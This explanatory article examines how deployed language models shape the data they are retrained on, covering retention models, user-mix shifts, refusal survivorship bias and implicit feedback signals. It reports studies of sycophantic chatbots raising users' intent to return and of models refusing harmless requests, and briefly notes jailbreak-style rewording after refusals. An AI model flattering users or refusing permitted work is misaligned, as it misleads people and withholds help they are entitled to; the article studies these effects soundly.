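# Feedback loops when deployed models shape the data they are retrained on

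## How use of a deployed model becomes its next training data

Chatbots and coding assistants run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies behind them usually release a version of a model, record how people use it, and train a later version partly on those records. This cycle is a deployment loop, and one pass through it, from one released version to the next, is a retraining round. Each released version affects who uses the product, what they ask, how they judge the answers, and which exchanges the company stores, so it partly determines what the next version learns.

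In machine learning, performativity means a deployed model's influence on the data later collected about it, an effect that predates chatbots. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a navigation app that tells so many drivers which route is fastest that the route fills up and is no longer the fastest. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" performs the act it names. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) includes chatbots and AI assistants among performative systems, along with election polls and credit scores. A formal theory that began in 2020 studies when repeated retraining settles.

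### From a prompt to the next model's weights

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next piece of text well across a vast collection of writing. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers and then rewarding the kinds of answers that people or automatic checks prefer. Records of use can enter the training data at either stage, but people's reactions to answers matter most in post-training.

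Much of post-training uses preference data, which are records of which answer to a prompt someone preferred. People cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict human preferences and score each answer. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model extends a limited number of human judgements, and any bias in them, to millions of answers that nobody has read.

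Explicit ratings are judgements that the company asks users for, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Implicit signals are behaviour that the company treats as feedback without asking for a rating, such as continuing a chat, keeping a suggested edit or asking for the answer again. Implicit signals are far more plentiful but harder to interpret, because someone who stops writing may have what she needed or may have given up.

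Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. The deployed version writes one, in the courteous tone that its earlier training favoured. She copies it, presses the thumbs-up and asks about registered post. The company's servers log all of this. Software checks whether her settings permit training on her chats, strips out names and addresses, discards spam and duplicates, and draws a sample of what remains. If the tenant's exchange survives, the engineers can use it in several ways:

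- They can keep only her prompt, have a newer model write fresh answers, and pay annotators to compare them.
- They can give the letter and its thumbs-up to the reward model, as evidence of what people like.
- They can train the main model on the letter directly, as an example of a good answer.

Suppose the company chooses the reward model. One thumbs-up changes almost nothing, but thousands of them on courteous letters lead the reward model to score courtesy more highly. Training then shifts the main model's weights towards courtesy, and the company releases the new version after testing it. The next tenant gets a slightly more courteous letter, and her reaction goes into the log.

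The choice among these uses determines how much the old version of the model can influence the new one. If the engineers keep only prompts, the old version can do so only through who used it and what they asked. If they also keep its answers and the thumbs-up ratings, those can influence the new version too.

### The probability of a training record

The steps in this example correspond to a simple formula. Let u stand for the user, x for what the user asks (including any earlier conversation that the model can see), y for the model's answer, and r for the rating, where "no rating" also counts as a value. The probability that an exchange at round t takes a particular form and ends up in the training set is

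Pₜ(u, x, y, r, kept) = Pₜ(u) · Pₜ(x | u) · Pₜ(y | u, x) · Pₜ(r | u, x, y) · Pₜ(kept | u, x, y, r)

The vertical bar means "given". This factorization is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any product and assumes nothing about how users behave. Dividing by the overall share of exchanges that the company keeps gives the make-up of the training set. The distribution map is the function that gives the data each possible model would produce if deployed. For a chatbot, it consists of the five factors. The developer can compute only the answer factor directly, because that factor is the model. The others depend on people and company procedures, and the deployed model affects them indirectly.

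A deployed model's behavior affects who uses it. A model that writes good code attracts programmers, and one that refuses to write violent scenes loses some novelists. This changes the user composition, meaning the shares of different kinds of users and tasks in the traffic. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of the wider field, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call the general case a sampling feedback loop, in which decisions change the relative size of the populations that supply the data. In extreme cases, a population disappears from the training data.

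A deployed model influences what people ask it, because they learn what it is good for and bring it those tasks. Sometimes the product also supplies the words. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the coding tool Codex gained a test feature in October 2026 that predicts the user's next message. The user can accept the prediction with the Tab key, then edit or send it. In a record of the conversation, an accepted prediction replaces what the user would have written.

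Users can rate only the answers they see. If the deployed version never gives a blunt answer, no record will show that some users would have preferred one, and the reward model will have to extrapolate from other ratings to score blunt answers.

Users can rate an answer highly for reasons other than its quality. OpenAI conceded in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that reducing sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering and agreeing too much, can lower user satisfaction. A model can also change users' standards, since people accustomed to one version may judge the next against it.

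Privacy settings and filters largely determine which chats are kept for training, but the deployed system also influences the selection. When OpenAI opened a separate health section in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised not to train its foundation models on conversations there, and said ChatGPT might suggest moving a health question from an ordinary chat into that section. Each time a user agrees, a chat that might have become training data no longer can. This protects privacy but leaves later training sets with fewer health questions than people ask. A change in August 2026 can add chats to the training data. When a user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular one, subject to their usual preferences on model improvement. People save the chats that turned out to be useful, so judging ChatGPT by saved chats alone would be survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by only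 the cases that remain on record.

Because the factors multiply, modest differences between groups can produce a lopsided training set without anyone intending it. Suppose half of a product's traffic comes from programmers and half from people chatting for companionship. The programmers rate 2% of their exchanges, the chatters rate 6%, and the developer keeps only rated exchanges. Out of 10,000 exchanges, it keeps 100 from programmers and 300 from chatters, so chatters supply 75% of the training set. If the next version attracts more chatters and their share of traffic rises to 60%, their share of the training set rises to about 82%.

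### Drift, model collapse and loops inside a conversation

Logs also change for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, users ask different questions when exams begin or a government redesigns a tax form. Fybish and Susnjak call such shifts exogenous and contrast them with the endogenous shifts that a deployment causes. In their medical examples, an ageing population is an exogenous shift, while a triage system that alters when patients arrive causes an endogenous one. Both appear in the formula as a change in Pₜ between rounds. They can't be told apart from a log alone, because the difference depends on whether the same records would have arrived if the company had kept the previous version.

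Model collapse is the loss of variety and quality that can set in when developers train one model after another on text that earlier models generated. Hardt notes in his review of this work that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise the process. In the pure form of model collapse, no user chooses the prompts, nobody rates the output, and all of it goes into the next training set, so the answer factor alone causes the collapse. In a deployment loop, people make choices at several points, and those choices may counteract the decay or change the model in other ways. The two processes overlap, since a company that trains on raw chat logs is training on its own model's text.

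A feedback loop within a single conversation does not change the model's weights. The model rereads its own earlier answers, so an early mistake or a flattering tone can reinforce itself over many turns. The loop ends when the user opens a new chat, unless a memory feature carries details across, and even then it affects only that user. If the company stores the conversation and trains on it, the conversation becomes part of the deployment loop, and a habit that developed in it can reach other users.

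### Loops in commercial products

Companies run deployment loops in commercial products at very different speeds. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI suggestions, has completed cycles within hours. Meta took a social chat model through fifteen versions over months. Speed matters partly because short cycles keep the training data close to on-policy, meaning generated by the same model version that is being trained. After a long gap, the company is training a new model on reactions to an older version.

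Most laboratories disclose little about which signals from users they train on, how heavily they weigh them, or what they discard. OpenAI made a partial exception for one component of ChatGPT. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them for each request. The router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI said it trained the router continuously on "real signals", and named three: users switching models, preference rates for responses, and measured correctness. It repeated this in GPT-5's system card, a technical and safety document. OpenAI did not publish the weight of each signal or the update schedule. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company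 DeepLearning.AI, lists the router's architecture and GPT-5's training methods and data as undisclosed.

Even this short description implies a feedback loop. The router picks a model, the user reads its answer, and if she then switches to the other model, the company can count the pick as a mistake. She can send this signal only if she is able to switch, and she will do so only if she suspects that a better answer was available. The launch announcement mentioned selecting the reasoning model from a menu only for paying users, so the people who could send the signal were probably not representative of all users. Measured correctness might correct for some of that bias if OpenAI measured it on questions with known answers, but OpenAI did not specify whether it did. The statement also covers only the router, so it does not establish that the same signals trained the models behind it.

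Fortune (2025) reported within days that developers were complaining of degraded performance and that many people blamed the router's automatic choice of model. OpenAI responded by adding manual "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes and, according to The Decoder, a way to see which model had written an answer. This must have changed the router's own data, because users who disliked its choices could now stop using it. Those who stayed on "Auto" were satisfied or indifferent, or had never opened the menu.

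On 11 December 2025, with GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for users on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, saying that it wanted "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which cites WIRED, put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. Automatic switching lasted longer elsewhere, and OpenAI still offered a setting to turn it on or off as late as GPT-5.5. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced that one model would handle both instant answers and deeper reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, with a slider for the amount of thought. This brought ChatGPT much closer to the single model that OpenAI had promised at the GPT-5 launch.

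According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, which covers workspaces for large organisations and universities, ChatGPT still moves to a higher thinking level automatically only in workspaces set up for specialised medical use, although older models may still reroute requests for safety or personal finance features. On the Business plan, a setting called "Higher intelligence" controls whether ChatGPT thinks longer on its own when the user has selected instant mode. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains where to find the setting, but not what data, if any, is used to train the decision.

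## How a model's behaviour changes who uses it

ChatGPT users who disliked the router's choices could switch to the manual modes, but people who dislike a whole product can stop using it. When they leave, they stop supplying training records. This changes Pₜ(u), the user factor in the formula for a training record, and therefore the mix of questions and ratings.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) modelled this process mathematically in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their opening example is a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with minority accents. Speakers with those accents become discouraged and stop using it, the company retrains it on data from the remaining users, and the next version may handle those accents even worse.

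### Retention and arrivals

In their model, every user belongs to one of several groups. A group's size in the next round depends on how many members stay and how many people join:

nₖ(t+1) = nₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ

Here nₖ(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, and bₖ is the number of newcomers per round. Rₖ(t) is the group's average loss, where loss measures how badly the model did on one request. The retention function ν (nu) converts average loss into the fraction of users who stay, which falls as loss rises. If retention holds steady, the group's size settles at bₖ / (1 − ν), where departures equal arrivals.

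Suppose two groups each gain 100 users a round. The product keeps 90% of one group and 80% of the other from each round to the next, so they settle at 1,000 and 500 users. The company then retrains the model on data from this mix of users. The new version suits the larger group better and the smaller group worse, so retention changes to 92% and 75%. If nothing else changes, the groups will eventually settle at 1,250 and 400 users.

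| Rounds after retraining | Larger group | Smaller group | Total | Smaller group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 33% |
| 1 | 1,020 | 475 | 1,495 | 32% |
| 5 | 1,085 | 424 | 1,509 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,141 | 406 | 1,547 | 26% |
| Long run | 1,250 | 400 | 1,650 | 24% |

Most of this is not visible in the total number of users, which dips by about five and then climbs to 10% above where it started, while the smaller group loses a fifth of its members. Retention across all users also rises, from 86.7% to 87.9%, entirely because the mix of users has changed. With the original mix, the new version would have kept only 86.3%. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study the same gap between an app's existing users and everyone who might use it. They find that, in the worst case, existing users appear to confirm a model's predictions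 while the wider population behaves contrary to them.

Models are usually trained by empirical risk minimisation, which looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the training data. This can favour a change that helps a larger group of users at the expense of a smaller one. When the data contain two users from the larger group for every one from the smaller, a change that lowers the loss for each member of the larger group also lowers the average, even if it raises the loss for each member of the smaller group by almost twice as much. At 1,250 to 400, the average still falls if the increase is three times as large as the reduction. The next retraining can therefore favour a change that would have raised the average loss on the previous data.

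Average loss can fall without reducing the number of users who leave. In the example, the product at first loses slightly more users than it gains. This can happen if retention drops more steeply where errors are already frequent, because average loss measures errors, not how many users leave because of them.

The groups need not start out unequal. Hashimoto and colleagues consider a model that has to give everyone the same number, though one group wants −1 and the other wants +1. An assistant with a single fixed answer length would face a similar problem if half its users wanted short answers and half wanted long ones. The loss is the squared distance between the number given and the number wanted. While the groups are equal in size, the best compromise is 0, and both have a loss of 1. If the fraction of users who stay is e to the power of minus the loss, as the paper assumes, about 37%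 of each group stays.

If chance raises one group to 51% of users, the best compromise moves to 0.02, so that group's loss falls to 0.96 and the other's rises to 1.04. More of the bigger group stays, and its lead over an equal split grows by about 10% in the next round (the exact factor for a small lead is 3/e). The lead keeps growing in later rounds until the model serves only one group. A similar pattern appeared in the paper's simulation, which had 1,000 newcomers per group each round and a simple classifier that served both groups well at the start. Random fluctuations upset the balance between the groups, and in most runs the classifier's accuracy for the losing group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

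Whether an equal balance between two groups of users is stable depends on how much improving the model for one group worsens it for the other, and on how sensitive retention is to loss. A language model can accommodate both groups more easily than a model that fits a single number to everyone, because it can write briefly for one user and at length for another if the prompt shows what each wants. The conflict is more likely to persist when users write similar prompts but want different things, for example in the default tone or how readily the assistant refuses.

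Newcomers also keep the smaller group from shrinking below a minimum size. In the worked example, it would still have 100 members even if nobody stayed for a second round. But arrivals are held constant in the example, and a product's reputation can deter people from trying it. If word spreads that a speech recogniser fails with a certain accent, fewer people with that accent will try it, and the group's minimum size will fall too.

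### Training for the worst-off group

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises loss on the worst plausible mix of users instead of the mix in the data. The developer chooses α, the smallest group share to protect. Training then considers every reweighting of the data whose chi-square divergence from the original, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most (1/α − 1)². To protect groups as small as 20%, the limit is 16. Putting all the weight on one group's data is a permitted reweighting if the group is at least that large, so its average loss cannot exceed the worst case that training minimises. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, information that most online services lack.

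In practice, the method ignores every training example with a loss below a set threshold and minimises the average squared amount by which the other losses exceed it. With a threshold of 1, an example with a loss of 0.8 contributes nothing, a loss of 1.2 contributes 0.04, and a loss of 3 contributes 4. Training therefore concentrates on the requests that the model handles worst. In the simulation where ordinary training became unstable, the robust version kept accuracy at about 80%, and it held 75% accuracy for a minority that made up 1% of the data.

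The paper also proves that a group's share of users stays above the chosen minimum as long as its share of newcomers does and the worst-case loss stays low enough in every round. It acknowledges that this condition on loss is hard to verify in practice. It leaves open how to tell what causes a high loss. Spam and deliberate nonsense can look just like the requests of a neglected minority, and the method gives them the same extra weight. This would make filtering more important for a company that trains on chat logs.

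An experiment with a text autocomplete tool tested how people would respond. The tool used simple next-word models trained on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard-American English, with the share of African-American English varying from 10% to 90%. Five mixes and two training methods made ten systems. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each used one system to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. A simulation used the 1,000 responses, 50 for each pairing of system and dialect, to estimate how the groups would grow or shrink.

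Robust training raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for the majority. Under the formula for long-run size, that increase in retention would double a group with constant arrivals. But the workers were copying tweets the researchers had assigned, not writing in their own dialect, and "retention" was based on their answers to a yes/no question. The experiment did not measure actual departures or train a model on data from the users who stayed.

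The workers' comments complicate the model's central assumption, because the loss was an imperfect guide to what people liked. Under robust training, the minority group was more satisfied than the majority, apparently because workers valued having slang completed more than having common words completed. The mismatch can be worse with a chatbot, since people may come back for answers that do them no good.

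### Do people return to flattering assistants?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. Two of the experiments used four posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writers of all four posts to be in the wrong. Participants imagined themselves as the writer and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's actions. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. They were randomly assigned a chatbot that took their side or one that disapproved.

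Participants rated how likely they were to return with similar questions. In the live chats, those with the flattering chatbot gave ratings 13% higher, an estimated difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.88). One of the two experiments with written dilemmas also found a 13% rise. In the other, where some participants were told that a human had written the reply, flattery raised the stated likelihood of returning by 0.96 points. Across the experiments, people also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, even though these replies left them less willing to apologise or make amends.

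This is good evidence that an assistant's behaviour affects whether people want to come back, but weaker evidence about how many would, because participants stated an intention right after a single session and nobody recorded whether they returned. The size of the effect also depends on the chatbot used for comparison. In the 2025 preprint of the work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that both live chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from people avoiding a chatbot that criticises them. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

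Flattery changes the mix of users only if it affects some kinds of user's return rates more than others'. If it made every kind of user 13% more likely to come back, the product would grow but the mix would stay the same. Cheng and colleagues tested whether traits such as age, gender, personality or attitudes to AI altered the effect on wanting to return, and found no significant differences. Their experiments may have been too small to detect modest differences, but the results give little reason to expect flattery to change the demographic mix of users. It could more easily change the mix of tasks. Someone who liked being told she was right about a quarrel might ask about the next one too, while using the assistant for spreadsheets as often as before. Quarrels would then make up a larger share of the logs and of any training set drawn from them.

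When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers after some users, attached to the older model's manner, protested. The protests don't show how many other users left without complaining, or whether those who left had used ChatGPT differently from those who stayed.

### ChatGPT's changing user base

ChatGPT's users and what they use it for have changed a great deal since its launch. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of consumer-plan messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. Early users were mostly men, but the gender gap narrowed, and use grew faster in lower-income countries. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from changes within groups of users who had signed up around the same time, and the rest came from differences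 between older and newer groups.

Many people who signed up for ChatGPT in the same month probably found new uses for it over time. But the group's usage can also change because some members leave. If those who came for work gave up and those who came for personal advice stayed, the group's messages would become more personal even if no one changed their habits. Separating the two explanations requires data on individuals, including those who left.

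The shifts continued in 2026. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), people over 35 sent a larger share of messages in the first quarter than before, though users under 35 still sent the most. Users with typically feminine names sent more than half of the messages for which OpenAI could infer a gender. Thrive Agency, a marketing firm that tabulated OpenAI's data, puts their share at 49.3% in April 2025 and 53.5% in March 2026. Japan rose from 43rd to 35th in messages per person, and the Dominican Republic from 53rd to 44th. By June, more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

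These figures describe who uses ChatGPT but cannot show why. In the worked example, the smaller group settled at 500 users, with 100 newcomers a round and 80% retention. Under the retention formula, it would settle at 1,000 if an advertising campaign doubled its newcomers to 200, or if a better model raised its retention to 90%. Its share of the user base would be the same in both cases. Only turnover would differ, with 200 people leaving every round after the campaign and 100 after the improvement. OpenAI's reports give shares and growth rates, but not departures by group.

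Several causes other than the model's behaviour could account for much of the change. OpenAI mentions its free plan and low-cost Go plan alongside the fast growth in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income. New technologies often start with a narrow set of enthusiasts before spreading more widely, which would raise the shares of women and older people even if the model never changed. OpenAI also leaves its coding tool Codex out of these statistics and says that technical work is probably moving there. A programmer who switches to Codex disappears from ChatGPT's figures, but OpenAI could still train on her work. People can also leave for a competitor, which changes both companies' training data.

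A change in users caused by price or marketing can also feed the loop. If a marketing campaign doubles arrivals from the smaller group, that group might go from a third of users to half. The next retraining then gives more weight to the model's errors on that group, which may reduce those errors and raise the group's retention. The same feedback that shrinks a minority can therefore help it grow once something outside the model has brought in enough of its members.

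Counting users can understate how strongly retention affects training data. OpenAI found that users sent 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than at the start. The figure comes from a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, excluding people who sent nothing in their first 28 days. If activity increases with time, a group whose members stay longer will supply a larger share of the logged messages than its share of users. In the worked example, the larger group ends up with 76% of users. If each of its members sent 50% more messages than a member of the smaller group, it would supply 82% of the messages.

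The evidence covers separate parts of the feedback loop. Cheng and colleagues measured how a model's behaviour affects people's intention to return, but they didn't track actual use or retrain a model. OpenAI's statistics track the user mix over years, but they don't connect it to particular model versions or to OpenAI's training data. Hashimoto and colleagues covered the most steps: they varied a model's training data, asked people whether they would stay, and simulated how the user mix and later models would change. They used a simulation for the last step because they judged a fully online experiment prohibitively expensive. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run one more easily. It would give two randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a model, record who stayed in each group, train a new model on each group's traffic, and measure how far the two new models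 had diverged.

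## How refusals, departures and reworded prompts distort the logs

If users leave a product because the model keeps failing at their requests, those failures disappear from later logs and the model appears to improve. This survivorship bias involves two factors in the formula for a training record: what users ask, Pₜ(x | u), and which exchanges the company keeps, Pₜ(kept | u, x, y, r).

Missing records distort estimates of how often a model fails when a record's chance of surviving depends on how the model behaved, because failures are then the records most likely to be missing. If a server fault instead deletes a random tenth of the logs, the rest still show roughly how often the model fails.

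### A refusal rate that falls by itself

Suppose 1,000 people each send a chatbot one request per round. The model always refuses 300 of them, even though their requests are harmless. After each round, half of the remaining refused users leave. The other 700 people get good answers and stay. Nobody new joins, and the company never changes the model.

| Rounds completed | Users the model refuses | Other users | Total | Measured refusal rate |
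|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30.0% |
| 1 | 150 | 700 | 850 | 17.6% |
| 2 | 75 | 700 | 775 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 38 | 700 | 738 | 5.1% |

The measured refusal rate falls by two thirds in two rounds, although the model would still refuse 300 of the original 1,000 requests. If the company retrains on these logs, the problem also carries less and less weight in training. If the engineers fix it after two rounds, the measured rate will fall by 9.7 percentage points, whereas the same fix at the start would have lowered it by 30.

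Collecting more logs of the same kind doesn't bring the estimate closer to 30%. With 775 requests, the usual 95% margin of error around 9.7% is about two points either way. With a hundred times as many users and the same pattern of departures, the margin would narrow to 0.2 points, but the estimate would still cover only the users who remained.

Weighting can correct the figure if the company knows how many people are missing. After two rounds, one in four of the refused users remains, so counting each remaining user four times restores the original 300. The company can get that fraction from account records for people who signed up and left, but not for people who never signed up because they had heard about the refusals. Weighting also fails once all the refused users have left, because there is no one to weight.

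Refused users can also stay and switch to other requests. If half of them did this each round instead of leaving, the measured rate would fall even faster, to 15% and then 7.5%, while the number of users would stay the same. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, modelled this kind of choice with data from LMArena, where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. In their model, the prospect of a refusal can affect both whether people make a risky request and which model they prefer.

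A company can create a similar gap by filtering its own data. Cursor did this when it removed broken tool calls (faulty requests to run another program) made by its coding model, Composer, from the training data.

### How people respond to refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). He trained a classifier to identify refusals and sort them by reason. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live prices, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. When an ethical refusal faced an ordinary answer, it won 4% of the time.

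Many of these refusals may have been unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for harmful content, flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. Some of the unflagged prompts asked for jokes or ways to cheat in video games. Refusals won 11% of comparisons when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not, so voters were slightly more accepting of refusals when the request was risky but still disliked most of them. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to give refusals low scores almost regardless of whether they were justified.

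Chatbot Arena probably records more displeasure at refusals than an ordinary chatbot would. Each prompt gets two answers, so someone who gets a refusal usually has another answer to read and a reason to vote. In a product with one model, the same person might close the window. Pasch also left out conversations with more than one prompt, so his results don't show what people did after a refusal.

People may prefer a wrong answer to a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants each rated 18 answers to factual questions. Some answers were correct and some were hallucinations, meaning plausible but false. Four of the five groups also saw refusals. Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.

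Participants rated unexplained refusals about 1.2 on a five-point scale. When the system refused 2 of the 18 questions, adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9. When it refused 4, adding a reason made no significant difference. Participants hadn't chosen the questions, so a false answer had no consequences for them, and somebody who needed the information might have judged differently. But a company that trains on satisfaction ratings has the same problem, because users often rate an answer before they have had to rely on it.

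Neither study measured whether refusals drive people away. Comparing refused and answered conversations in a log exaggerates the effect, because people who send risky prompts tend to write fewer messages whatever the model replies. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided this problem by using the randomness in language models' output. A model given the same prompt twice may refuse once and answer once, which creates a natural experiment. He compared near-identical prompts in two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, adjusted for their content and riskiness, and checked whether the user sent another message.

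Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of model and user pool. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment made a large difference for some models. For Koala-13b, an open chatbot, it reduced the estimated gap from 21 points to 3.

These estimates concern the next message in a conversation, not whether the user came back the next day, and they come from sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. Still, they suggest that users leave more slowly than the worked example assumes. If 10% of the refused users left each round instead of half, the measured refusal rate would still be 26% after two rounds, and it would take ten rounds to fall to 13%. The bias would grow more slowly but be harder to notice.

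The estimated negative effect of a refusal shrank across three versions of GPT-4, from 17 points for the March 2023 version to 13 and then 10 for the January 2024 version. Later refusals may have been better worded or better justified. Or the people who minded refusals most may have already stopped using the site, which would make the falling estimate itself an example of survivorship bias. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, and Kireyev cautions that his estimates depend on the users as well as the model. The estimated effect for GPT-4o was 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample that he had enriched with risky conversations.

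His method also fails where it would be most useful. Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, refused 68% of the risky prompts, so predictably that too few answered prompts were left for comparison. In the worked example, the model refuses the same requests every time, so there would be nothing to compare.

### What silence means

Some systems count a user who stops writing as having given up, although she may have got what she needed. *TRACE* (2026) describes software that searches conversations for signs of dissatisfaction and gives an abruptly abandoned session the same full weight as a thumbs-down.

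Users' reports suggest that short conversations succeed more often than longer ones. *MonitrLLM* (2026) compared transcripts with participants' reports of whether they got what they wanted. Participants reported failure in 12% of conversations with a single prompt and 30% of those with follow-ups. A rule that counted every single-prompt conversation as a failure would therefore have been wrong for 88% of them. It would also have missed about four fifths of the failures, which happened in longer conversations. *TRACE* looks for a narrower category, sessions that end abruptly, but its software still has to infer from the log which endings were abrupt.

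A long conversation isn't a reliable sign of interest. In *MonitrLLM*, failed conversations averaged 6.1 user messages and successful ones 3.1. Harder tasks probably need more messages and fail more often, so the extra messages may not have caused the failures. But a company that trained its model to prolong conversations could end up rewarding answers that people had to keep correcting.

Few users say outright whether they are satisfied. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, for nine weeks. These users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 0.6% of turns, in about 2% of conversations. The researchers tried to infer satisfaction from the mood of follow-up messages, but a third of the conversations had only one user message and so no follow-up.

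*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar proportions for WildFeedback, a dataset of 88,920 WildChat conversations. GPT-4 had labelled 12% of them as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction, leaving more than four fifths with neither label. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that the rate also varies between services, with users commenting on the model's answers more often in WildChat than in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

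The failure rates in *MonitrLLM* imply that about 23% of its conversations failed, nearly twice the share of WildFeedback conversations in which users voiced dissatisfaction. The gap suggests that failures users don't complain about could be common, but the two groups of users differ too much for it to show how common they are.

Unreported failures distort training most when some users complain more readily than others. Suppose a model fails at 20% of coding requests and 20% of requests for advice. If half of the disappointed programmers complain but only a tenth of the disappointed advice-seekers do, the logged failure rates will be 10% for coding and 2% for advice, and the company will probably work on coding.

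Complaints are still useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained a model to favor its own new answers to a request over answers users had complained about. A model with 7 billion weights improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test of realistic tasks. But WildBench's tasks come from WildChat, which also supplied the complaints. If some kinds of request had already disappeared from WildChat, they would be missing from both the training data and the test, and the loss would not show up in the score.

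### Rewording a prompt until it works

Some users reword their request when an answer disappoints them, instead of leaving or complaining. In Kireyev's sample of risky conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, refused users may have been more likely than others to send another message, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Of the messages sent after a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the request, and 17% used tactics typical of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions), compared with 5% of messages sent after an answered request.

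Refusals can add records as well as remove them, because some users reword a refused prompt and try again. One user may leave five versions of the same request in the log, and a refusal rate calculated per message would give that user more weight than someone who gave up after the first refusal. If one version succeeds, it enters the log as an ordinary answered prompt, even though the user worded it that way only because of the earlier refusals.

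*Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023), the most detailed early study of this process, collected 169,620 prompts that people typed into the image generator Midjourney in early 2023. The researchers grouped the prompts into threads, each a series of attempts at one picture, and treated a request for a larger version of an image as a sign of approval. In threads of at least ten prompts, the prompts grew longer and their wording more predictable, with more repeated words and more "magic words". These are terms such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which users believe improve a picture but which add little to the description. Midjourney did not change during a thread, so all of the adaptation came from the users.

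Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider two explanations. Users may see the first image, realise what they forgot to mention, and add it, which would explain longer prompts with more complex sentences. Users may also be learning which words the model responds to well, whether or not those words describe what they want, which would better explain magic words and repetition. The researchers conclude that both happen, but don't estimate how much each contributes.

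The evidence for a shift towards the model's preferred language is weak. The researchers measured predictability with GPT-2, a separate language model, and longer texts tend to be more predictable anyway. A user who types "highly detailed" may simply want a detailed picture. Only 645 of the 107,051 threads reached ten prompts, so the trends describe unusually persistent users and leave out everyone who was satisfied or gave up sooner. The differences were also small. A classifier given only the prompt correctly predicted whether the user had approved the image 58% of the time, against 50% by chance.

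Users may reword a prompt to add missing details or to suit the model, and the two explanations call for different training data. Suppose someone asks for a lighthouse in a storm and approves the tenth image. If her last prompt adds that the lighthouse is red and seen from the sea, the developer should pair the image with that prompt, because the first one didn't include those details. If her last prompt adds only "8K, highly detailed", it would be better to pair the image with the first prompt, so that the next version learns to produce such an image without the extra phrase. Training on the last prompt would instead teach the next version to rely on that phrase, and new users would have to learn it too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that uncritical training on such data could reinforce a model's existing preferences, though they did not train a model to test this.

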